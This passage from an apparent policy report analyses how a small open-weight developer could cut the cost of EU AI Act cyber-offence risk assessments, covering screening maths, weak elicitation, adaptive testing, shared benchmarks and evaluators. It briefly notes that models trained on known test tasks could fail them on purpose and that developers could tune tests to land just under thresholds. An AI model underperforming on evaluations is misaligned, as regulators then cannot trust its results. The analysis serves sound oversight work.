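| CyberGym | The most flaws and the greatest variety, which makes small differences easier to detect | Apparently the highest |

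HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym are all on the frontier, because each includes versions that neither of the others can match at a lower burden. A regulator could therefore ask for HonestCyberEval first and require BountyBench or CyberGym only if there are signs of higher risk.

The case study ranks the burdens but doesn't estimate what they cost, and the costs could change the ranking for a small company. Attempting each of the 1,507 CyberGym tasks once costs about $1,500 if each attempt uses 2 million tokens at $0.50 per million. A week of a specialist's time costs about €3,000 in the low case of the example company's budget, so BountyBench could easily cost more than CyberGym if it took a week longer to set up.

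The proposed screen is also out of date. o1-preview solved nearly all of the screen's tasks in 2024, so few models above the 10^25 threshold are likely to fail it in late 2026. Nearly every model would then go on to the expensive stage, and the screen would save almost nothing. The company would need a harder screen, perhaps a small selection of recent flaws.

Published solutions are less of a problem in a screening test than in most tests. A model that remembers an answer looks more capable than it is, so the developer pays for a second stage of testing it didn't need, but doesn't clear a dangerous model as a result.

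### A two-stage plan in numbers

If S is the price of the screen, F the price of the full assessment and q the share of models that go on to it, the average cost per model is

S + q × F

Suppose the screen costs €5,000, the full assessment costs €80,000 and 30% of models need the full assessment. The average cost per model is €5,000 + 0.3 × €80,000, or €29,000, compared with €80,000 if every model has the full assessment. At these prices, the screen saves money if it clears more than 6.25% of models.

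The danger is that the screen clears a model it should have stopped. If d is the share of models that are dangerous and s the share of those that the screen catches, the share of all models that pass wrongly is

d × (1 − s)

If 10% of models are dangerous and the screen catches 95% of those, 0.5% of all screened models are dangerous but cleared. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The screen sends 95 of them to the full assessment, along with 205 harmless ones, and clears the other 700, of which 5 are dangerous.

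Screening 1,000 models in this way saves €51 million but misses five dangerous ones, or one for every €10.2 million saved. If each added €14 million of harm a year, as in the earlier extortion example, the first year's harm would be €70 million, more than the saving. This comparison assumes that the full assessment would have caught all five and that their developers would have withheld them.

A stricter pass mark might be better value. If the screen sent half of all models to the full assessment and caught 99% of the dangerous ones, the average cost would rise to €45,000, and only one model in 1,000 would be dangerous and still pass. Each additional dangerous model caught would cost €4 million. A developer has little financial reason to choose the stricter mark, so the AI Office has good reason to want a say in setting it.

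The average cost is of limited use to a company with one model, because the company pays either €5,000 or €85,000 and has to set aside the larger amount before it knows the result.

### How weak elicitation lets models through

The 95% in this plan depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's ability. Suppose the screen has 12 tasks and sends on any model that solves at least one. If a dangerous model has a 22% chance on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that the screen catches it is

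1 − (1 − 0.22)^12 ≈ 95%

The minimal reasoning setting described earlier cut GPT-5's CyberGym score from 22% to 7.7%. With 7.7% in the formula, the chance of catching the model falls to 62%, and 3.8% of all models pass wrongly instead of 0.5%.

| Dangerous models caught by the screen | Dangerous models cleared, per 1,000 tested | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | €29,000 |
| 80% | 20 | €27,800 |
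| 62% | 38 | €26,360 |

The average cost falls as the screen gets worse, because fewer models go on to the second stage. A developer that looked only at its spending would mistake the weaker screen for an improvement. The table also holds the number of harmless models flagged constant, but weak elicitation would probably reduce that number too, making the apparent saving larger.

Adding a second cheap screen helps less if it has the same weaknesses as the first. Two independent screens that each miss 5% of dangerous models would together miss 0.25%. But if both use the same poor scaffold, the second will probably miss any dangerous model that the first missed for that reason. A developer should save money by using fewer and simpler tasks in a screen, without cutting the reasoning effort or token budget for each attempt.

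### Savings the Code already allows

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also uses staged testing. Throughout a model's life, signatories run "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute, a new group of users or access to new tools. These tests do not have to meet the strict standards for full evaluations, and a worrying result leads to a deeper assessment.

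However, the lighter tests are in addition to the full assessment before release, so the example company could not publish its model just because a screen had cleared it. One recital might allow this, since it accepts a less advanced method if that method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. In the two-stage plan, a model that the screen clears still has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous (5 in 700), down from 10% before the test. The chapter doesn't specify what probability would count as conclusive.

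Signatories also don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. If the company releases an update that mainly improves translation, it can probably reuse its scenarios, isolated network and documentation. It cannot assume that the old test scores still hold, because the chapter gives further training, new tools and more computing at the time of use as examples of changes that can require a new report. Rerunning a few dozen of the earlier tasks would be a cheap way to check whether the model's cyber skills have changed.

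### Comparison with a model already considered safe

A company can save more if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model on a given systemic risk. For that risk, it then doesn't have to use external evaluators before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the comparison holds for every systemic risk, the company also avoids updating its report every six months. External evaluators account for about a third of the example company's budget in the low case and 18% in the high case.

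The company must still write scenarios, run light benchmarks and justify the comparison in its Model Report. The conditions are demanding for a company with a single model:

| Condition | Difficulty for the example company |
|---|---|
| The reference model came onto the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or its developer found its risks acceptable in a full assessment and sent the AI Office the report | Models from before July 2025 may be weaker than the new one, and full reports on later models need not be public |
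| The company has sufficient visibility into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | It has no earlier model of its own, and competitors keep much of this information secret |
| Nothing else suggests that the reference model's risks are unacceptable | An incident involving that model could end the comparison |
| The new model creates no materially different harm scenario | Publishing weights creates new scenarios if the reference model runs only on its developer's servers |
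| The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and cyber ability, within a negligible margin of error | Chance alone can make the new model look better |
| No known difference between the models would materially increase the risk | The company may not know what the differences are |

The main obstacle is visibility into the model used for comparison. The Code assumes that a signatory has this visibility into its own models. For other models, it assumes this only if the signatory has all the information it would need to carry out a full assessment itself, including the weights. A large developer can compare each model with its last one. A small firm that downloads a competitor's open weights can test that model's skills, but it can't see the training data or the competitor's internal test results. The firm may argue that it knows enough, but it must then allow a wider safety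 margin for the missing information.

The condition on scores also needs a margin of error. If two models are equally capable, the new one scores higher on any one benchmark about half the time, so the chance that it scores no higher on any of five independent benchmarks is about 3%. Without a margin, the condition would exclude nearly every model that is as capable as its reference, but a wide margin would let more capable models through.

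The reference model serves a different purpose from the existing open-weight model in the company's scenario. If that existing model is dangerous, a new model of equal skill may add no marginal risk, but the existing model cannot be a safe reference.

A reference model can also lose its status later. The company then has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped, but by then its own model's weights are already public.

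### Two triggers instead of a compute threshold

All these savings apply only once a model falls under the duty. In his study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren proposes screening models earlier to help decide which ones the duty covers. He would classify models by two triggers: high general capability, and harmful tendencies that safety benchmarks reveal. He argues that a model with modest general scores could still be dangerous in one field.

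Every general-purpose model would undergo inexpensive capability tests and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. A group of experts would set a minimum level, and models that scored below it and showed no warning signs would generally be exempt from further safety tests. Models above that level, and any intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would undergo targeted tests, including tests for cyber offence.

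This could help the example company, whose model is no longer among the most advanced. But the first stage has no cyber test, which is a serious gap. A small model trained specifically for security work might have unremarkable general scores and never reach the second stage. Adding a dozen cyber tasks to the first stage would cost little and reduce this danger.

It is also unclear whether the proposal would require a model to meet both triggers or just one. The duty would apply to more models if one were enough. The study is an outside expert's opinion, written when the Code was still in its third draft, and does not represent the Commission's position.

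### Fewer tasks

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reduces testing by giving new agents only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and left the agents' ranking largely the same. When the agents ran on scaffolds that had not been used to choose the tasks, the best reduced sets still ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly.

The scores themselves were less reliable. Under the same conditions, the reduced sets explained at best 65% of the variation in full scores, compared with 90% when the scaffolds were familiar. The study therefore advises against using its method for absolute claims about capability, which most risk tiers require. The method is suited to checking whether the example company's model is better than another, although it is most likely to rank two models in the wrong order when they are nearly equal.

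The method also needs full-test results from five to ten earlier agents. After a large jump in ability, testers may have to run the full test again. On one benchmark of 65 tasks, only four fell within the 30 to 70% range, too few to be useful.

### Choosing the next task from the last result

Item response theory, which developers of school and university entrance tests use, offers a more flexible approach. It estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty on the same scale. The probability that a model solves a task is

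P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability, β the task's difficulty and α how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The amount that one attempt reveals about θ is α² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance. With α = 1, a task that the model solves half of the time gives a value of 0.25. A task that it solves 1% of the time gives about 0.01, so a tester would need 25 times as many such tasks to learn as much.

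An adaptive test uses this to choose each task based on the results so far. *SecProbe* applied the method to its security tasks with models that were not used to calibrate them. The adaptive test needed 140 tasks to reach a set level of precision, compared with 181 chosen at random and 194 in a fixed order. This is good evidence of a moderate saving, but the tasks tested skill at repairing flaws, which is an imperfect guide to skill at attack.

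*cua-speedrun* (2026) had less encouraging results when it estimated agents' scores on OSWorld, a test of general computer use, from 32 of the test's tasks. A method inspired by item response theory was off by 8.08 percentage points on average, compared with 5.08 points for choosing tasks at random within bands of difficulty. The more complex method had only eight agents to learn from, and a small developer with newly written tasks may have even fewer.

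According to *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), choosing tasks purely for how much information they provide tends to yield tasks that are too hard and too similar, and makes the estimated score less accurate. Choosing tasks across a range of difficulty counteracts this.

A tester can also start with a prediction of a new agent's score, based on how the same model or scaffold performed in other combinations. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found that such a prediction, made before the agent had attempted any tasks, was as accurate as an estimate from about ten random tasks. This saves little money, and it could make a safety test underestimate a dangerous model. The prediction pulls the estimate towards what similar agents have done, while the test is meant to find a model that can do something they could not.

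### Stopping attempts early

Testers can also save money by ending some attempts early. *EarlyEval* uses records of earlier agents to train two programs, one that predicts success and one that predicts failure, and stops an attempt when either prediction is confident enough. On three general benchmarks, this cut 13% to 26% of the steps and changed agents' scores by one to two percentage points on average.

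This saving is attractive for cyber tests because most of the money goes on attempts that fail, but the program also stops some attempts that would have succeeded. In one setting on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, about 11% of the runs it ended as failures would have succeeded, and the method understated the scores of the three leading agents by 1.2 to 4.6 points. This is probably because the program learned to recognise failure from weaker agents, and a stronger agent can recover from positions where they would have been stuck.

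None of these methods would save the example company much. Halving its computing bill would reduce the total cost by about 1% in the low case of its budget and 4% in the high case. Running fewer tasks would also leave fewer transcripts to read and fewer environments to adapt, which could save more.

### Rare successes on the hardest tasks

All these methods are least reliable when a model succeeds only occasionally. A filter that keeps tasks of medium difficulty drops the hardest ones, and an adaptive test is unlikely to select them. A program that stops attempts that appear to be failing may stop the one in fifty that would have worked. That attempt could matter more to the company's scenario than the rest of the test, because the criminals have two months to keep trying.

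Even a long run of failures can make a success rate look lower than it is. In a simulation in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a procedure with a known success rate of 1 in 70 failed all 256 times, which had about a 2.5% chance of happening. The approximation used earlier for runs of failures would have put the upper limit on the success rate at 1.2%, below the true rate of 1.4%. Resampling the results to estimate the error did not help, because every resample contained only failures.

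In attacks with several steps, the danger also depends on whether an attacker keeps the progress made so far. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives approximate formulas for an agent that has to pass k milestones in a row, with a small probability p at each and B attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is about

B × p^k

If it keeps each milestone it has passed, the chance is about

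(B × p)^k / k!

With three milestones, a 0.2% chance of success at each and 100 attempts, the first formula gives less than one in a million and the second about one in a thousand. A test that resets the network after every failure could therefore greatly understate the risk from an intruder who keeps a foothold.

A reduced test also estimates only the score on the full benchmark. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes that score from performance on the wider range of tasks the benchmark represents. Even if the company knew its model's exact success rate on every benchmark task, it would still be uncertain how the model would perform on flaws outside the benchmark.

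The company could save money on easy and medium tasks and run the hardest ones in full. At $0.50 per million tokens, five attempts at each of 40 hard tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most $5,000. Stopping those attempts early might save about $1,000, which is little compared with the harm that could result from missing a rare success.

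## Sharing tools, results and test facilities

Running fewer and shorter tests saves little on the fixed costs of an assessment, such as building test networks and writing tasks. Unless developers share this work, each has to pay for it separately. A recital on cooperation in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes shared evaluation methods and infrastructure as a source of efficiency, but it does not oblige signatories to share.

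Sharing can also make results easier to defend. The Code requires tests that others can reproduce, and its glossary lists using publicly available tools and technical standards among the ways to show that a test is reproducible. A company that runs a well-known test in well-known software has less to explain than one that wrote its own test and software.

### What developers can share

| What is shared | Cost it lowers | What the borrower still has to do |
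|---|---|---|
| Software for running tests | Adapting each test | Isolate the machines and set the budgets |
| Public task sets | Writing tasks | Check that the tasks fit the scenario and are recent enough |
| Ready-made cyber ranges | Building networks | Host, reset and watch them |
| Scenarios and risk models | Specialists' and experts' time | Adapt them to its own model and form of release |
| Results on a common base model | Computing | Use the same set-up, and test its own changes |
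| Evaluators' time | Preparation for each evaluation | Provide access and answer questions |

Test software passes tasks to the model, gives it tools in a closed environment, records each step and calculates the score. AISI publishes a free framework for this, called Inspect. Its extension, Inspect Cyber, lets testers describe a cyber task and its machines in configuration files, so that another laboratory can run the same task. The example company's budget allows about a month to adapt four public tests. If shared software cut the work from a week to a day per test, the company would save about €9,400 in the low case.

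Sharing tasks could save more. Writing 50 tasks based on recent flaws accounts for about €106,000 of the high case. If five companies wrote them together, each would pay about €21,000 and spend some time agreeing on what to write. The saving lasts only while the tasks stay new, because the company's scenario requires flaws disclosed after its model was trained.

Scenarios are easier to share than tasks because they contain little that is specific to one model. The Code also lets signatories use estimates produced with other providers when they forecast how soon they will reach a higher risk tier. A panel of nine security experts would cost the company €81,000 on its own, or about €16,000 if five companies split the cost equally. But a scenario written for a model that runs on its developer's servers may assume that the developer can close an attacker's account, and an open-weight company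 would have to rewrite that part.

Companies that adapt the same open-weight model could share test results on the original, but each would still have to check whether its own training had changed the model's abilities. Most such companies fall outside the duty, so the example company would gain more from published results on the model it uses for comparison. Testing that model uses half of the company's tokens, which cost about €1,000 in the low case and €52,000 in the high case. The company could skip this test only if somebody else had tested the model with the same tasks, scaffold and token budget, and had reduced its refusals.

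Companies can also share documents. METR (2025) released the text of a safety and security framework into the public domain, with sections on risk analysis, standards for tests and the Model Report. A company that borrows such a text can save drafting time, but it has to follow what it adopts. The Code requires signatories to check at least once a year whether they have kept to their own framework, so a company that copied promises meant for a larger firm could end up breaking them.

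### The Systemic Risk Index

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public set of results grouped by the Code's four systemic risks. The September 2026 version covers 18 models and uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The source code and data are open, so developers can add their own models.

The software, built on Inspect, first gives the model each item as published. It then varies the item in four ways: different wording, a more or less formal tone, a different framing, and a follow-up request to reconsider. Finally, it places the request in a simulated workplace with documents and a role for the model. The original version doesn't count towards the score, because the model may have seen it in training. Where an item has no fixed answer, two language models grade the response.

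Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means safer. The average view uses all the versions that count, while the worst-case view uses only the lowest score for each item. The models scored 14 to 37 points lower under the worst-case view than under the average view. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 87.9 to 73.1, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model, fell from 72.4 to 35.8.

Some of this fall is simple arithmetic. If a model gave a safe answer 90% of the time in each of five versions, independently, its average would be 90 but its worst-case score would be

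100 × 0.9^5 ≈ 59

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 89.9 and fell only to 73.2 in the worst case, which suggests that its unsafe answers were concentrated on the same items. The worst-case score is still the better guide to misuse, because someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the request.

Three benchmarks count towards the cyber score. AgentHarm records whether the model agrees to carry out cybercrime and fraud, but provides no tools for doing so. CySecBench grades responses to requests for offensive material on a scale from refusal to a complete answer with code. The third, from CyberSecEval, uses requests based on techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. None of them has the model attack a system, so the score mainly measures willingness to help.

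The score reflects how often models refuse and does not measure their ability. In the worst-case view, OpenAI's models scored 67.9 on cyber offence, while those of the French developer Mistral, which seldom refuse, scored 10.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless had the best result on AISI's simulated company network in July 2026, and Mistral's low score does not show that its models could complete such an attack.

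Users of the dashboard can give weight to ability with the formula

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c a measure of capability and w a weight between 0 and 1. A model with s = 80 and c = 50 scores 80 if capability has no weight, about 63 at equal weight and 50 if only capability counts. But c comes from an index of general ability, so a modest model with special training in hacking would look safer than it is.

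The grading looks reasonable. On cyber items, one of the two grading models matched human raters about as closely as the raters matched each other, though the comparison covered only 25 responses. A separate check found that 22 of 24 rewritten cyber items still tested the same harm.

The example company could not rely on the index to show that its model is safe to publish. Users can train away the refusals that earn a high score, and the index is not meant to certify models as safe or compliant. A grade could also mislead readers. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

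The company could still use the cyber items to prepare for other tests. Before paying for long attacks, it could run the items on a version it had trained to refuse less often, and a low score would confirm that most refusals had gone. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could also use the items as a cheap first check of its safeguards.

### The AI Office's tender

The AI Office issued a €9,080,000 tender for contractors to help it assess systemic risks, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Five of the six lots each covered one kind of risk, and the cyber-offence lot was worth about €2 million. The sixth, worth about €1.1 million, was for testing AI agents.

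The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice describes work much like the assessment that developers carry out under the Code. For each risk, the contractor runs workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. It brings public tests into that framework and builds new ones that are "private to the Commission". It also writes a reference procedure and a reporting template, briefs the Office on new developments and carries out more complex studies on request, such as uplift trials. The contractor for the sixth lot supplies software, cloud support and methods for running agents on many benchmarks.

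Some of the winners have announced their contracts. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, reported in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years. Its partners include SaferAI, whose researchers developed the cyber risk models discussed earlier. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the contract for sociotechnical risks. A search found no similar announcement for the cyber-offence lot, so it is unclear who is building the Office's cyber tests or how far they have got.

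Keeping the new tests private makes sense because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them, or could train on them by accident. This concern does not apply to the reporting template, and applies only partly to the scenarios and thresholds. If the Office published these, the example company would know which results worry the regulator and how much detail to report, which could bring its costs closer to the low case of its budget.

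If the Office publishes thresholds, a developer could adjust its tests until its model scores just below them. The Office could reduce that risk by also checking some models with its private tests, but it would need staff to do so. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the safety unit at just over 40 people, well short of the 100 that the Code's chairs wanted.

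### The EU action plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) includes two test facilities that are easy to confuse. One is an EU evaluation capacity for AI models, due in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. The Commission wants it to test models' capabilities and safeguards independently and to help providers comply with the AI Act and the Code. The Commission also wants providers to have the option of a European evaluator, because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU.

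This capacity could help the example company, which has to find an external evaluator. But an evaluation by the capacity would not be a certificate, since the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body. The Commission's description also includes no price and no provision for giving small firms priority.

The other facility is a secure testing platform that ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre were to develop by the end of 2026. It is for organisations, such as power companies and public authorities, that want to test how well AI can defend their systems. They bring their own model access and tools, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their methods. The platform will include cyber ranges, mostly adapted from existing ones, and companies can offer their own environments for others to use.

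The example company cannot rely on this platform for its assessment. The Commission states that the platform is not meant to evaluate whether general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, which it considers a different task requiring different skills. Much of the work does differ, but a replica of a water company's network could serve both purposes, and building such replicas twice would be wasteful. The Commission could let evaluators use the replicas under separate rules.

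The platform's progress is hard to judge from outside. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary page last updated on 24 November 2026, still described the platform as planned. This is weak evidence of a delay, since the Commission may not have revised that part of the page.

Help with computing may come sooner. The European Union's (2026) factsheet on the plan lists access to AI Factories, EU-supported centres that offer computing and other services, for testing, training and deploying models "for cyber resilience". It is unclear whether testing a model's attack skills before release would qualify. Even free computing would cut the example company's bill by only 3% in the low case, excluding repeat tests, and 8% in the high case.

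| Facility or product | Who can use it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New tests from the tender | The Commission only | Contractors at work on at least two lots |
| Scenarios, thresholds and template from the tender | The Commission, unless it publishes them | No commitment in the notice to publish |
| EU evaluation capacity | Providers, with results that also inform the AI Office | Planned for 2027 |
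| ENISA and Joint Research Centre platform | Organisations testing AI for defence | Due by the end of 2026 |
| AI Factories | Projects on cyber resilience | Opening gradually |

### Who counts as an external evaluator

Under the Code, external evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and secure ways of handling information. A signatory that searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without an external evaluator. It must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much expertise is enough, so a company could pay for an evaluation that the AI Office later discounts.

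The European Commission's AI Office is developing a system that would score external evaluators of general-purpose AI models on their qualifications and on their independence, meaning freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October, titled *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change.

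Clear scores for evaluators would help a small company that has no experience of choosing one. They could also raise prices if only a few evaluators score well and every provider wants to hire them.

A group of small developers that jointly hired an evaluator could make it more independent as well as spread the cost of preparation. An evaluator with one client depends on that client for all its income, while one with five equal clients depends on each for only 20%. Two small developers that tested each other's models for free would save more money, but each would have a reason to be lenient, so the arrangement would probably score badly on the independence criteria.

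### Published tasks leak into training data

Models trained on public tasks can score too high on them, which makes comparisons unfair. If the comparison model has seen the tasks and the example company's model has not, the company's model will look safer than it is.

The Systemic Risk Index rewords its items to avoid the problem. Rewording changed no model's score by more than 3.5 points on average, so either the models had not memorised much or new wording is too small a change to stop them using what they had memorised. Rewording would help even less with hacking tasks, because a model that has memorised how to exploit a particular program can recognise the program however the tester describes it.

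A better remedy is to publish half the tasks and keep a matched half private. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 public tasks and 25 of 100 private ones. The standard error of the difference is about 6.5 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is unlikely to be chance and suggests the model has seen some of the public half. Developers could practise on the public tasks and report results on the private ones.

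The private half has to stay private during testing, but an evaluator who tests a closed model through its developer's servers sends every task to that developer. The Code bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluator's permission. An evaluator can run a copy of an open-weight model in its own isolated network, so the developer never sees the tasks.

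### Test tools can help attackers

Software that checks whether an attack worked can also help train a model to attack, because it supplies the automatic feedback that such training needs. A strong scaffold makes a model more useful to criminals as well as to testers. Publishing tasks based on recent flaws is also risky while many organisations have not yet installed the fixes.

Publishing in stages reduces this risk. The basic test software and tasks based on old flaws can be open to all, since similar material is already public. Whoever runs a shared collection could restrict the strongest scaffolds and the newest tasks to vetted testers, and publish each task once most users have patched the flaw it uses. The delay should be longer than three months, because many IT service providers take more than that to install critical patches.

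However, vetting could exclude the companies that most need to borrow the tools. An unknown company with 60 staff has a shorter track record than a large laboratory, and a criminal group could pose as one. The custodian could instead run the tests itself and return only the results. This would be safer because the company would never hold the tools, but the custodian would need more staff and computing power.

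### Shared tests have the same blind spots

If every developer uses the same tests, they all miss the same things. Suppose ten dangerous models each undergo a test that misses 10% of such models. On average, one model gets through, whether the developers use separate tests or share one. But the chance that all ten get through is one in ten billion if the tests fail independently, and one in ten if the developers share a test that either catches all ten models or misses them all.

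Real tests fall between these extremes. The example still matters for systemic risk, because ten models missed in one year could do far more damage than one missed each year for ten years. A shared scaffold would be a likely cause of such a failure. Agents using the four scaffolds tried on CyberGym solved partly different tasks, so developers that all used the same scaffold could miss many of the same abilities.

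Developers can still benefit from sharing if each adds something of its own, such as a second scaffold or a dozen tasks drawn from its scenario. The Commission's private tests could provide another check, but they would be less independent if the contractors relied heavily on the public benchmarks that the tender also asks them to bring in.

### Companies fear exposing secrets

Evaluators need some commercially sensitive information. Depending on the test, the Code requires signatories to provide access to the model's internal workings, relevant training data and past results. A company that publishes its model's weights may still want to keep secret its training data and the list of tests the model did badly on.

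The Code requires evaluators who need confidential information to agree to protect it, and the AI Office has its own legal duty of confidentiality. Sharing with competitors is harder, because they will still know what they have read even if they sign a contract. The companies could instead send their results to a neutral body that publishes only totals. The Commission proposes this for its platform, where ENISA would combine the test results.

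Combined results can mislead if companies submit only their favourable ones. If 20 models are tested and the developers of the worst five don't report their results, the published average will be better than the true one. Companies could prevent this by registering each test before they run it, so that missing results are visible.

### Someone has to pay for upkeep

Shared tasks become less useful as models learn them and can eventually solve them all. If half of a 50-task set needs replacing each year, at 20 hours per task, the replacements take about three months of work and cost €35,000 to €53,000. Split among five companies, that is €7,000 to €11,000 each per year, not counting the cost of people to maintain the software and answer questions.

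The cost is small, but a free public task set gives each company a reason to let the others pay. A members-only set solves this problem and keeps the tasks out of training data, but it would exclude newcomers. The duty may also cover too few small providers to share the cost.

Public funding is a better fit because the whole EU benefits when a developer detects a dangerous model before release. The tender already funds similar work for the regulator. Publishing each test once the contractors replace it would give small companies a steady supply of tests at little extra cost.

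### What the example company could borrow

The table shows estimates of what the company could save by borrowing, before any help from the EU. These assume that ready-made scenarios save half a month of a specialist's time and the METR text saves a month of an operations employee's. The saving on recent tasks depends on finding four partners, and the saving on comparison results depends on another tester having used a suitable set-up.

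| Borrowed item | Saving, low case | Saving, high case |
|---|---|---|
| Results on the comparison model | €1,000 | €52,000 |
| Test software | €9,000 | €14,000 |
| Recent tasks written with four other companies | None, as this case has no new tasks | €85,000 |
| Scenarios and risk models | €6,000 | €9,000 |
| Framework text | €6,000 | €8,000 |
| **Total** | **€22,000** | **€168,000** |

Borrowing would therefore save roughly an eighth of the budget in either case. The saving is limited because the largest costs concern the company's own model. The company's specialists have to get the model to show its full ability, train and test a version that refuses less often, and read the transcripts. The company also has to keep its test network isolated, even if it copies someone else's design.

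Even if outside help were free, the company would still have to describe how publishing its weights could lead to harm, set its limit on acceptable risk and justify the release in its Model Report. A shared risk model can supply the number of criminal groups, but not how much the company's own AI model would help them. If the borrowed tests missed a dangerous ability, the company would still be responsible under the Act as the provider.

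If the EU evaluation capacity were free and replaced the commercial evaluators, the company would save a further €60,000 in the low case and €240,000 in the high case, in each case more than all the borrowed items save together. But it will not open before 2027, too late for a company that publishes its weights earlier.
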